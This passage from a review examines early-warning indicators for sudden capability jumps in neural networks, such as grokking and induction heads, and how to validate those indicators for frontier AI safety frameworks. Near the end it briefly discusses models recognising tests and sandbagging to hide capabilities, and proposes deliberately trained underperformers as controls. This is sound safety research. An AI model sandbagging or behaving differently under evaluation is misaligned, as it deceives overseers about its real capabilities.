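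The delay depends strongly on the amount of data. For one operation, when the network was trained on 25 to 30% of the table, each one-point drop in that share raised the median time to generalise by 40 to 50%, so going from 30% to 25% multiplies the time by five to eight. With weight decay, which constantly pulls the weights towards zero, the network needed less than half as much data as with most other changes to training. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, fitted a formula to 384 configurations of a simpler network. Doubling the data cut the time to about a quarter, and doubling the network's width cut it by a sixth. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

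A matched run without grokking is harder to guarantee. The obvious method, switching off weight decay, may only delay grokking. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* that their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar restraint on the weights, but the million-step run by Power and colleagues grokked without weight decay.

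Another method is to choose a harder operation. Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, used a² + ab + b² and a³ + ab as controls because neither generalised from half the table. However, Power and colleagues list a² + ab + b² among the operations that need relatively little data to generalise. Xu reports only that no control exceeded 78% test accuracy. Guessing would give about 1%, so some controls may have partly generalised. A table filled with random answers would be a safer control because it contains no rule to learn.

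### Circuits that copy earlier patterns

The second transition occurs in transformers, the networks behind today's language models. They read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and their attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. Olsson and colleagues described one kind of attention head, the induction head, in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). If "Potter" followed "Harry" earlier in a text, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" after the next "Harry".

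A previous-token head in an early layer labels each token with the one before it, so "Potter" carries the label "Harry". The induction head, in a later layer, finds a label that matches the current token and copies the token that carries it. Induction heads form within a short stretch of training, during which the loss changes noticeably. Olsson and colleagues checked that this stretch did not coincide with a scheduled change in weight decay or in the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step.

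Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the time an induction head takes to emerge grows with the square of the length of text the network reads at once, so doubling the length quadruples the time. In *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) held parts of the network fixed during training and identified three subcircuits that interact to form the head.

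Chance also affects whether and when a small model learns a capability. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) compares ten random seeds of Pythia, a family of public language models. All ten learned a simple repetition task at 160 and 410 million parameters. At smaller sizes, some seeds never learned it, and the rest learned it at different times.

This transition is easier to block than grokking. A network with only one layer cannot combine the two heads, and if the training text has no repetition, an induction head would not improve the network's predictions.

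### Is the jump only in the metric?

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolation. In 2023 Schaeffer and colleagues replied that many such jumps appear only because of the choice of metric. For example, a ten-token answer might count as correct only if every token is right. As the chance of getting each token right rises steadily from 50% to 70% to 90%, the share of correct answers rises from 0.1% to 2.8% to 35%, so the ability seems to appear suddenly although the model improved gradually.

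The choice of metric cannot explain every jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a transformer can solve at a given difficulty only if it has enough layers, whatever the metric. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, concludes that continuous metrics smooth out some jumps but not others.

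Induction heads emerge suddenly even when measured on a continuous scale. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, measured how much better Pythia models predict the repeated part of a random sequence, using a log-probability scale. The advantage rose from 0.022 after 1.07 billion tokens of training to 9.7 at the next checkpoint, at about 2.1 billion. Test loss, which is also continuous, drops suddenly in grokking.

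A real jump in behaviour can have gradual causes. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, describes experiments in which many attention heads slowly developed induction-like behaviour but their combined effect was abrupt. An indicator that tracks such components could give a warning before the capability appears.

The metric also affects statistical warnings. If researchers test a network on 100 fresh questions each time, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point when its true accuracy is 1%, and 5 points when it is 50%. The variance of the score therefore rises 25-fold as the network learns, even if its stability has not changed.

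### Indicators found by looking back

Nanda and colleagues worked out how a small transformer adds modulo 113. It places each number on a circle and adds by rotating, as with hours on a clock. It does this at five key frequencies, each of which spaces the numbers differently around the circle. They used this finding to build two progress measures, quantities that change smoothly before the jump. Restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its output. Excluded loss is its loss on the training data when those frequencies are removed, and it rises as the network comes to depend on them.

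In the main run, the network memorised its training data in 1,400 epochs, or passes through the data. Over the next 8,000 epochs, restricted loss began to fall and excluded loss rose as the rotation mechanism formed, while ordinary test loss stayed flat. Test loss fell sharply only after that, when weight decay removed the memorised answers.

However, Nanda and colleagues took the key frequencies from the finished network, so someone watching the run live would not have known which ones to track. They acknowledge that they could not predict when the transition would happen.

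In *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024) used the local learning coefficient, an indicator that requires no knowledge of the mechanism. The coefficient comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which different weights can give the same behaviour. It describes how quickly the set of almost equally good weights shrinks as the tolerance ε decreases. The volume of that set is proportional to ε^c, apart from a logarithmic factor, where c is the coefficient.

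In a network with two weights, x and y, a loss of x² + y² is below ε inside a disc of area πε, so c = 1. If the loss is x² alone, y can take any value in the neighbourhood, and the region is a strip of width 2√ε, so c = ½. Flattening the valley from x² to x⁴ lowers c further, to ¼. The coefficient is therefore related to the flattening valley behind critical slowing down, but directions that were always flat also lower it.

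Hoogland and colleagues tracked the coefficient in a language model of about three million parameters and used the plateaus in its curve to divide training into five stages. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, which suggests that the coefficient responds to real changes inside the network. But they found the plateaus by smoothing the recorded curve, and they report that the stages coincide with the changes, not that the coefficient gives advance warning of them.

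In *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024) predicted the model size at which an ability would appear, rather than the point in training. They took small models that performed no better than chance on a task and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further on that task. This made the ability appear in smaller models than usual. By varying the amount of fine-tuning data, they estimated the size at which it would appear without fine-tuning. In some cases they could accurately predict whether models trained with up to four times as much computing power had the ability. They tested the method on four benchmarks that larger models were already known to have learned, so the study provides little evidence on how often it would predict an ability that never appears.

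### Alarms that also go off in the controls

In 2026, Xu added runs that never generalise and measured the commutator defect, which is how much the result of two training steps depends on their order. The order makes no difference if the slope of the loss is the same everywhere nearby, so the defect reflects curvature. The alarm went off when the defect reached ten times its early value and was above a fixed minimum of 20. In all 12 runs that grokked, this happened 600 to 1,600 steps before test accuracy reached 90%.

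However, the defect also grew 30- to 50-fold in the two control operations, well past the tenfold mark. It eventually grew at least 500-fold in the runs that grokked, but Xu acknowledges that this difference is visible only in retrospect. Memorisation alone might have raised the defect in the controls, because the defect is roughly proportional to curvature divided by the size of the gradients, the slopes that training follows, and memorised examples produce small gradients.

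Xu (2026), in *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry*, then tried the same rule on two language-like tasks. In one, networks translated commands such as "jump twice" into actions. Twelve runs generalised, eleven of them after an alarm and one without. Xu emphasises that the lead time grew faster than the time to generalise (power-law exponent 1.18, R² = 0.99), reaching 97% of that time in the slowest run.

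This law is not evidence that the alarm responds to an approaching transition. The 11 runs generalised between steps 1,700 and 115,000, but the alarm always came between steps 700 and 3,000. An alarm fixed at step 1,000 in every run would give nearly the same law, with an exponent of 1.21 and an R² of 0.985. Subtracting a fixed number of steps shortens fast runs proportionally more than slow ones, which pushes the exponent above 1.

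Xu's interventions are better evidence that the curvature is connected to grokking. Suppressing the part of each training step that lay outside the network's main directions of movement delayed or prevented generalisation in all three kinds of task. Amplifying the defect sped up generalisation in the two language-like tasks but had no effect in arithmetic.

Xu also found a statistic that separated the groups better. A gap in the spectrum of recent weight changes shrank in all 12 runs that grokked with weight decay, but in only one of 12 matched runs without it. Weight decay itself may have shrunk the gap, much as the copper, and not the approach of collapse, may have slowed the *Paramecium* cells.

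*Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (Truong, Truong and colleagues, 2026) measured how evenly a network's internal activity spreads over the available directions. Spectral entropy is 1 if all directions are equally active and 0 if a single one dominates. In all ten seeds, it fell below about 0.61 before the network generalised, by 1,020 steps on average, but it also fell in networks of a simpler design that never grokked. The team also fitted a formula for the remaining time, which gave forecasts 12,370 steps ahead on average. The 95% range was 6,000 steps either way, so a typical forecast would put generalisation between 6,370 and 18,370 steps away.

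### Forecasts fixed before the runs

Howe fixed the rules before training new networks to test them. He first used 466 existing grokking runs to show that alarms can be fragile. An alarm that combined several measurements gave a median warning of 10,400 steps on image data without false alarms, but the warning dropped to zero when he changed the training method in a way that separated weight size from generalisation. Another indicator had given 34,200 steps of warning, but it failed on fresh runs because it had mostly been detecting the experimenter's intervention.

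For induction heads, he trained 30 two-layer transformers that differed only in their seed, on an artificial language with repeated passages. To block the transition, he trained ten more on the same language without repetition and five with only one layer. The alarm went off when the previous-token score, a measure of how strongly a first-layer head attends to the preceding token, reached 0.10. Copying ability emerged in all 30 networks, between steps 5,650 and 7,400, and the alarm came a median of 975 steps earlier. The order in which the alarms went off closely matched the order in which copying emerged (a correlation of 0.977). The best threshold on training loss predicted that order equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. None of the 15 blocked networks set off the alarm.

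Howe then set a fixed forecast that copying would emerge 825 to 1,125 steps after the alarm. It was right for all ten new networks with a different width and less repetition, and for nine of ten trained on a new language. He published each rule before running the test, but in his own repository rather than an independent registry.

There were no false alarms partly because the controls were easy. In the first language, a previous-token head was no help without repetition. Howe therefore made a second language in which knowing the previous token helps even without repetition, and all ten blocked networks set off the alarm. A stricter rule, which also required early signs of copying at the same moment, gave no false alarms in either language. Across all the experiments, the appropriate rule gave none in 33 blocked runs, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 9%.

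The fixed delay also failed. Halving the learning rate increased the gap between alarm and emergence 2.27-fold, and halving the number of examples per step increased it 2.35-fold. Across 80 runs, however, the alarm came at a fairly constant 84% of the time to emergence. The final rule predicts emergence at 1.11 to 1.36 times the alarm time, and it was correct for all five networks trained with a new learning rate. For an alarm at step 5,500, it predicts emergence between steps 6,105 and 7,480. This range is almost as wide as the spread among the original 30 seeds, so making the rule more robust removed most of its precision.

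These forecasts are the strongest of the group, but they do not use a generic warning signal. The previous-token head is half of the copying mechanism, so it has to form first, just as young bass had to be present in Peter Lake before there could be a large adult population. Researchers can use this method only if they already know the mechanism. Howe notes that most capabilities of concern have no known precursor, and that frontier laboratories have only one run of each model and no blocked versions.

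### Why a network need not slow down

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. If the loss near a minimum is ½hx², where x is the distance from the minimum, then dx/dt = −hx, and the recovery rate is the curvature h. Critical slowing down would require some outside change to gradually reduce h to zero. But grokking and the formation of induction heads can happen while the data and settings stay constant, as the weights move to a new place.

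A network with two weights that it multiplies together illustrates the difference. Suppose their product w should equal 1, the loss is ½(1 − w)², and the two weights start equal and small. Following the slope downhill then gives:

dw/dt = 2w(1 − w)

This is the logistic equation from the first section, with a growth rate of 2. If w starts at 0.001, the loss falls by only 10% in the first two units of time, then drops to 6% of its starting value in the next two. The network starts near w = 0, an unstable equilibrium from which deviations grow at a steady rate of 2. It is never in a valley, so there is no recovery to slow down, even though the loss appears to plateau and then drop suddenly.

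An ensemble of such networks would still give a false signal. Early on, small differences in the networks' starting values grow at the same rate as w, so the standard deviation across seeds doubles every 0.35 units of time. The coefficient of variation stays constant because the mean grows equally fast. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes this kind of plateau in larger linear networks, which learn different parts of a task at different speeds.

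Other theories of grokking do involve a stable state, but not all of them predict slowing down. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a memorising valley and a generalising valley that exchange dominance. Both can be steep when this happens, as at a Maxwell point. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that random variation in the training steps eventually pushes the network over a ridge. Slowing down may then be weak or absent, as *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* (2026) points out.

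In the escape theory, the logarithm of the waiting time is proportional to the number of examples per step divided by the learning rate. If this held exactly, halving the learning rate would lengthen a wait of 1,000 steps to a million. When Xu lowered the learning rate about 330-fold, the time to grok rose only about 680-fold, from 200 steps to 136,000. This increase looks more like the result of steady drift than of a wait for a rare jump, at least in these networks.

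The drift might act as a driver. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) reports that networks grok when the overall size of their weights shrinks to a critical value. At three learning rates spanning a tenfold range, this value was 48.9, 48.7 and 49.1, although the time to reach it varied sevenfold. If the size of the weights slowly reshapes the valley for the rest of the network, the theory of critical slowing down could apply.

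But this does not seem to hold for all grokking. On a different task, Lin and Wang (2026) found in *Mapping the Emergence of Regularization-Driven Dynamics in Grokking* that the size of the weights stayed within about 4% of its initial plateau value before generalisation. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) cites a warning that "phase transition" is a metaphor here, because deep learning operates far from equilibrium.

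### The nearest tests of slowing down

A direct test would track variance, autocorrelation and recovery from small disturbances in networks approaching a transition, and in matched networks where the transition is blocked. Nobody appears to have published one. Lin and Wang came closest to the disturbance part of this test. They took 70 runs that grokked, briefly raised or lowered the weight decay at different points before generalisation, restored it, and recorded how much earlier or later each network generalised. The experiment used 239,260 branched runs.

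In one run, the network had fitted its training data by epoch 375 and reached 95% test accuracy at about epoch 9,600. Disturbances before about epoch 5,000 shifted the time it reached 95% in no consistent order. From around epoch 5,000 to 5,500 onward, a stronger increase in weight decay consistently made generalisation happen earlier and a stronger decrease delayed it, even though test accuracy was still no better than guessing. The same pattern appeared in two other tasks.

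The networks' response does change, but the change would be hard to use as a warning. To measure it, the researchers have to train every disturbed copy until it generalises, and by then they already know when the transition happens. They also analysed only runs that grokked, so the false-alarm rate can't be calculated. The result does not look like a loss of resilience. A population near a fold becomes easier to push into another state, whereas late disturbances changed when a network generalised but were less able to push it towards a different solution.

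*Tunneling the Loss Landscape* (2026) reports that model copies branched off at the start of training drifted apart, while copies branched off later stayed almost identical for a long time. The paper compares this to glass, which relaxes more slowly as it ages. If training has this property, autocorrelation could rise with age in every run, even when no transition is coming.

The evidence on variance and susceptibility is thinner. In *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, Salah and Yevick (2025) propose forecasting grokking from the variance in a network's performance when they randomly switch off some of its units (dropout). This measures the network's sensitivity to damage at one moment, not how long the effects of a disturbance last. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* (2025) found an abrupt change in the correlations between units during the first 100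 steps of learning to recognise digits. This change coincided with a change in how the loss fell, so it was not shown to be a warning.

Slowing down is clearer when researchers compare runs with different settings. *Grokking at the Edge of Linear Separability* (2024) analyses a simple classifier whose training data are on the verge of being separable by a flat boundary. The closer the data are to that critical point, the longer the classifier can stay with a poor solution before it generalises. This delay can grow without limit, and the paper compares it to critical slowing down. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) derives a similar slowdown at the point where a model can only just fit its training data exactly, and its simulations match the predicted times.

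In both cases the driver is a property of the data or the model and stays fixed during each run. This resembles the 2012 yeast experiment, in which each population stayed at one dilution factor. A long delay indicates that the chosen setting is close to a critical value, but not that a particular network is about to generalise. In the classifier, the slowdown also delays the event a developer would want to predict.

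## What a controlled validation of AI precursor indicators would require

Google, Anthropic and OpenAI already act on early warnings. Each publishes a safety framework that lists dangerous capabilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or carrying out cyberattacks, and explains what the company will do as its models approach them. The frameworks rely on tests to reveal a capability before a model has it, but the companies offer little evidence that tests can do this.

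### Early warnings in the developers' frameworks

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) comes closest to an explicit alarm. It defines Critical Capability Levels, at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Google sets alert thresholds below these levels, meant to flag that a model may reach the critical level before the next full assessment. It tests models against these thresholds with extra tools and computing time, to allow for what users might add later. If progress is too fast for the remaining margin, Google may test more often or move the thresholds.

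Such a margin works when progress is gradual. Suppose the alert threshold is a score of 60, the critical level is 80, and the next assessment is three months away. A model that scores 60 now and gains five points a month will score 75 at that assessment, still below the critical level. But a jump like the one in the Pythia models' copying ability would take the score from below 60 to above 80 with no alert in between. Google's account of the process doesn't report past lead times, misses or false alarms, and it acknowledges that the assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

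According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), an early version called for a sixfold buffer between current models and a dangerous capability. Anthropic dropped the figure in October 2024 because the science of evaluations was not mature enough to determine how large the buffer should be. It now says it cannot specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold. Instead, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, in which it argues from all the available evidence.

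One of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that automates AI research. A model can cross it if the pace of AI progress doubles, or Anthropic expects it to, and automation is a plausible reason. An observed doubling is a consequence of the capability, so it comes too late to be a precursor. Attributing the doubling to automation also requires an estimate of how fast progress would have been without it, and AI development has no control comparable to the reference lake in the lake experiments. Anthropic revised this threshold in April and July 2026, says it "has proven difficult to operationalize", and suggests that earlier or more easily measured thresholds may be sensible.

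OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two levels, High and Critical. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum analysis, points out that the document does not discuss the details of the capability tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company decided on 7 August that its unreleased model Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from 1 September, confirms that it does. With the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step.

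The first indication was therefore correct, but it may not have come before the capability. Astra may already have had these skills on 7 August, in which case the 25 days measure how long OpenAI took to gather evidence. A precursor has to change while the capability is still absent. The review *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) concludes that the field lacks real-time indicators that would warn of rapid capability gains. It proposes tracking several measures, including how much code AI agents write and how many experiments they run. These are reasonable candidates, but they would need the same testing as any other indicator.

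### A transition with a known date, and runs that never reach it

The experiments on yeast and lakes suggest how to run controlled tests of AI precursor indicators. This approach is inferred from that work and is not an established protocol, although Howe's tests on induction heads already include several parts of it.

Researchers first need a capability whose onset they can date without using the indicator, just as Dai and colleagues mapped the yeast fold before testing any signal. They also need to define onset carefully. Howe originally dated it to when a model reached half its own best score, but switched to a fixed level of performance after one outlier late in training broke that rule. Measurements must also be frequent. In OLMo-2, a public language model, Howe found the precursor after one billion tokens of training, when copying was still absent, and found copying at 21 billion. These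 measurements establish the order but not the length of the warning. Testing should continue after onset because capabilities can fade, as when the smallest Pythia model partly lost its induction heads late in training.

The study also needs matched training runs that never acquire the capability, because warning signals were nearly as common in water fleas kept too cool for an epidemic as in those approaching one. A run that has not acquired the capability by the end is a poor control, since an alarm may be correct if the capability would have emerged later. Researchers have to make the capability impossible by removing the data that teach it or by using a network that cannot support it.

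Some of these controls should be deliberately difficult. Howe's simple alarm went off in all ten blocked networks once the language led them to develop the precursor for another reason. The equivalent control for a hacking capability would be a model trained on plenty of ordinary code but nothing about exploiting security flaws. An indicator that measures programming skill rather than hacking ability would give a false alarm on that model.

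Researchers should fix the indicator, its threshold, the testing schedule and the definition of onset before the runs begin. Clements and Ozgul instead chose the best of 127 composites using the same *Didinium* populations they scored it on. The validation should also compare the indicator with a simple baseline, such as the model's ordinary test score, because in eight US lakes, water temperature and chlorophyll warned of blooms better than the metabolic rates did. Developers may soon be able to record these rules in their safety documentation. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that structured safety documentation should be a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for good results.

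### How many runs

Dai and colleagues could estimate slow recovery from five days of data because they had at least 46 yeast populations at each dilution factor. A study of AI models needs many seeds for a similar reason. The number of seeds depends mainly on the false-alarm rate the study has to rule out.

Suppose 30 control runs give no false alarms. If the true rate per run is p, the chance that 30 independent runs all stay silent is (1 − p)³⁰. This falls to 5% when:

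p = 1 − 0.05^(1/30) ≈ 0.095

At 95% confidence, then, the result still allows a true rate of up to about 9.5%. If few models are approaching the capability, most alarms could be false at that rate. Lower limits need many more controls:

| False-alarm rate to rule out | Controls needed if none gives an alarm | Controls needed if one does |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | 46 |
| 5% or more | 59 | 93 |
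| 1% or more | 299 | 473 |

Planning for the middle column is risky. An indicator with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would produce at least one false alarm in 59 controls 45% of the time, and so fail a test it should pass. With 93 controls and one alarm allowed, it would fail 24% of the time. The same arithmetic applies to misses, so detecting the transition in 30 runs out of 30 is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 9.5%.

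These figures assume independent runs. If results from the same training dataset have a correlation of 0.5, thirty seeds split evenly across three datasets provide only about as much information as five or six independent runs. Repeated summers in one lake similarly provide less information than summers in separate lakes. The value of 0.5 is invented, but the possibility of such correlation is a reason to vary the data and the network design as well as the seed. Controls must also train for as long as the runs they are compared with, because false alarms become more likely as a record gets longer.

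All this is feasible for small models. Howe trained 118 small language models on a single consumer graphics card. Running 59 controls and 59 ordinary runs for each of four ways of producing a capability would take 472 training runs.

### Four routes to the same capability

A validation would need to test more than one method of improving a model, because yeast gave a stronger warning under heavier dilution than under sucrose shortage for the same loss of resilience. A developer can make a model larger, train it on more data, add reinforcement learning, or give it tools such as a web browser. Researchers could compare these methods by measuring the indicator at the same success rate for each, just as Dai and colleagues plotted their indicators against resilience. If the indicator crosses its warning threshold at 5% success when data increase but only at 60% under reinforcement learning, no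 single threshold would work for both.

Combinations of drivers matter too, because the simulated yeast recovered faster while losing resilience when two drivers changed together. Something similar could happen with pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before reinforcement learning begins. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, describes a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits on pretraining loss and other measurements. Each company would adopt the same limits and would not cross one until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Kaplan, who is Anthropic's chief science officer, calls pretraining loss an excellent research tool but notes that it does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows.

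If a developer builds a smaller model than its last one but gives it far more reinforcement learning, the new model could have a worse pretraining loss and still be much better at hacking. A study that varied only the amount of pretraining would miss this failure of pretraining loss as an indicator.

### Disturbing some runs and stopping others

One group of runs should receive deliberate disturbances, because timing the recovery of algal films on rocky shores revealed a slowing that indirect statistics missed. At regular intervals, researchers would copy the network, add a small random change to the copy's weights, keep training both, and measure how long the copy's loss takes to return to the original's. They would do the same in blocked runs. If recovery slows only before the transition, critical slowing down becomes a plausible explanation. If it slows equally in both groups, the slowing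 is probably a normal effect of longer training.

A larger disturbance could measure something like resilience. Extending Snell and colleagues' fine-tuning method, researchers would fine-tune copies of the network on 10, 100 or 1,000 examples of the task and record the smallest number that brings out the capability. That number should fall as the network gets closer to acquiring the capability and stay high in the blocked runs. Testing a copy leaves the original network unchanged, which gives AI researchers an advantage over biologists, whose tests can alter the population. Bacteria that had been through frequent washouts, for example, regrew faster afterwards.

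The last part is a trial in which training stops when the alarm goes off. With small networks, researchers can copy the checkpoint at that point, continue training one copy and stop the other. The continued copy shows whether the capability would have appeared, and the stopped copy shows whether the alarm came early enough to prevent it. A further set of runs should stop at alarm times taken from other seeds. The 2015 experiment in Peter Lake lacked this kind of control, since it had no comparison lake where nutrient additions ended on an unrelated date. If the alarm carries information about the particular run, fewer networks will have acquired the capability when stopped by their own alarms than when stopped at times from other seeds, for the same average amount of training.

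Stopping too late is worse when training a model than when fertilizing a lake, because a network keeps what it has learned, whereas Peter Lake's algae died back when the fertilizer ended. In Howe's experiments, the alarm came about 84% of the way to emergence. If that held for a capability emerging on day 90 of a large training run, which nobody has shown, the developer would have about 14 days to act. OpenAI took 25 days to go from suspecting that Astra was Critical to concluding that it was, so a developer who waited for that kind of confirmation would stop too late.

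In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and kept its largest planned run on hold while it gathered evidence from smaller ones. This is the nearest real case of halting training at an alarm, but it didn't test the alarm. The company was also responding to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face, it used the time to strengthen its containment and monitoring, and it reports no comparison run.

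*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (2026) proposes a different kind of trial for a warning system shared between companies. Teams would take part in exercises with scenarios such as an insider stealing a model or a surge in capabilities at several companies, and the organisers would compare how quickly people respond with and without the system. Response speed matters because a warning helps only if people act on it. But the organisers write the scenarios, so the exercises cannot show whether a real indicator changes before a real capability appears.

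### What may not carry over to frontier models

A frontier developer usually has one run of each model and no matching run in which the capability was blocked. Howe considers a library of blocked runs the most useful thing that larger laboratories could adopt from the small experiments. A developer could use less compute by copying the model near the end of training and removing the relevant data from the copy's remaining training. Doing this for the last tenth of a run adds about 10% to the training compute. The copy would be an imperfect control because it might already have learned most of what the capability requires.

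Differences in model size complicate validation even when the measurement stays the same. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2025) traces part of the difficulty of predicting scores on multiple-choice tests to the wrong answers. A model that gives the right option a 40% probability will choose it if the other three have 20% each, but not if one of them has 50%. Forecasting the score therefore also requires forecasting how probability shifts among the wrong answers, which the paper suggests may be possible. Until someone does this, a threshold calibrated on small networks may correspond to a different level of skill in a large one.

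Some capabilities also appear after training ends. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argued that most planned laws assumed capability comes from larger pretraining runs, just as companies were turning to reasoning at the time of use. A new prompt or tool does not change the weights, so an indicator calculated from the weights alone has the same value before and after. The driver changes in one step, so there is no gradual approach to detect. Google's practice of testing models with added tools is sensible, but it covers only the tools testers think of.

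Unlike yeast cells, which grow the same whether or not someone is counting them, an AI model may recognise a test and behave differently. Anthropic warns that AI systems may become better at detecting and manipulating tests, and OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) treats awareness of evaluations as a question of whether results hold outside the test. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* lists sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, among the areas for which the company was still developing evaluations. Sandbagging would cause systematic errors, because the models most able to hide a capability may also be the most capable, and missed warnings in those models would do the most harm. A validation study could include networks that researchers have trained to underperform on recognisable tests, and check whether the indicators still give a warning. Indicators that read a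 network's internal activity might do better here than test scores, but this has yet to be tested.

A more basic remaining difference is that people choose the level at which a capability counts as dangerous, whereas the fold in the yeast is a property of the population itself. If a model's success rate on hacking tasks rises steadily from 10% to 90% over a year and the threshold is 50%, the model undergoes no qualitative change at 50%. There would be no critical slowing down to detect, and a line drawn through the past scores would give a better warning.

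Google may also raise an alert threshold if a model reaches it while still far from the critical level. This is reasonable, but the false alarm will not be counted unless Google keeps a record of the original threshold. Definitions can differ even within one company. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which deals with its legal obligations, notes that the company's Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently.

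### Whether the small study is worth running

Controlled validation in small networks is useful mostly for rejecting bad indicators. If an indicator gives false alarms in small networks with a known transition and proper controls, there is little reason to trust it on a frontier model, and running the test takes little compute. Howe might have mistaken a probe that mostly detected his own intervention for his best indicator if he had not had fresh runs to test it on. There is also some evidence that results from small networks transfer. The precursor of induction heads appeared before copying in three separate families of public models with up to about a billion parameters, and the thresholds for the two OLMo generations were fixed in advance.

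A company might treat a passed validation test as a guarantee that an indicator will keep working. In ecology, spatial signals looked promising after one bloom in Peter Lake but gave little warning in 2019. Howe's combined grokking alarm failed under a new training method, and the measurements that broke were the ones that had kept its false alarms low. The alarm with the fewest false alarms was therefore also the most likely to miss a real event. Frontier developers change their methods constantly. A manager who trusts a silent alarm may relax other safeguards and end up worse off than one who had no alarm.

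Both arguments are sound, but they apply to different uses of the result. Failure in small models is a good reason to drop an indicator, while success is a reason to start recording it on large models, with the rule fixed and the other safeguards left in place. That record would grow slowly. If five developers each contributed four models a year that never acquired the capability in question, they would need about three years to collect 59 controls, and by then they would no longer use the training methods that produced the early models.
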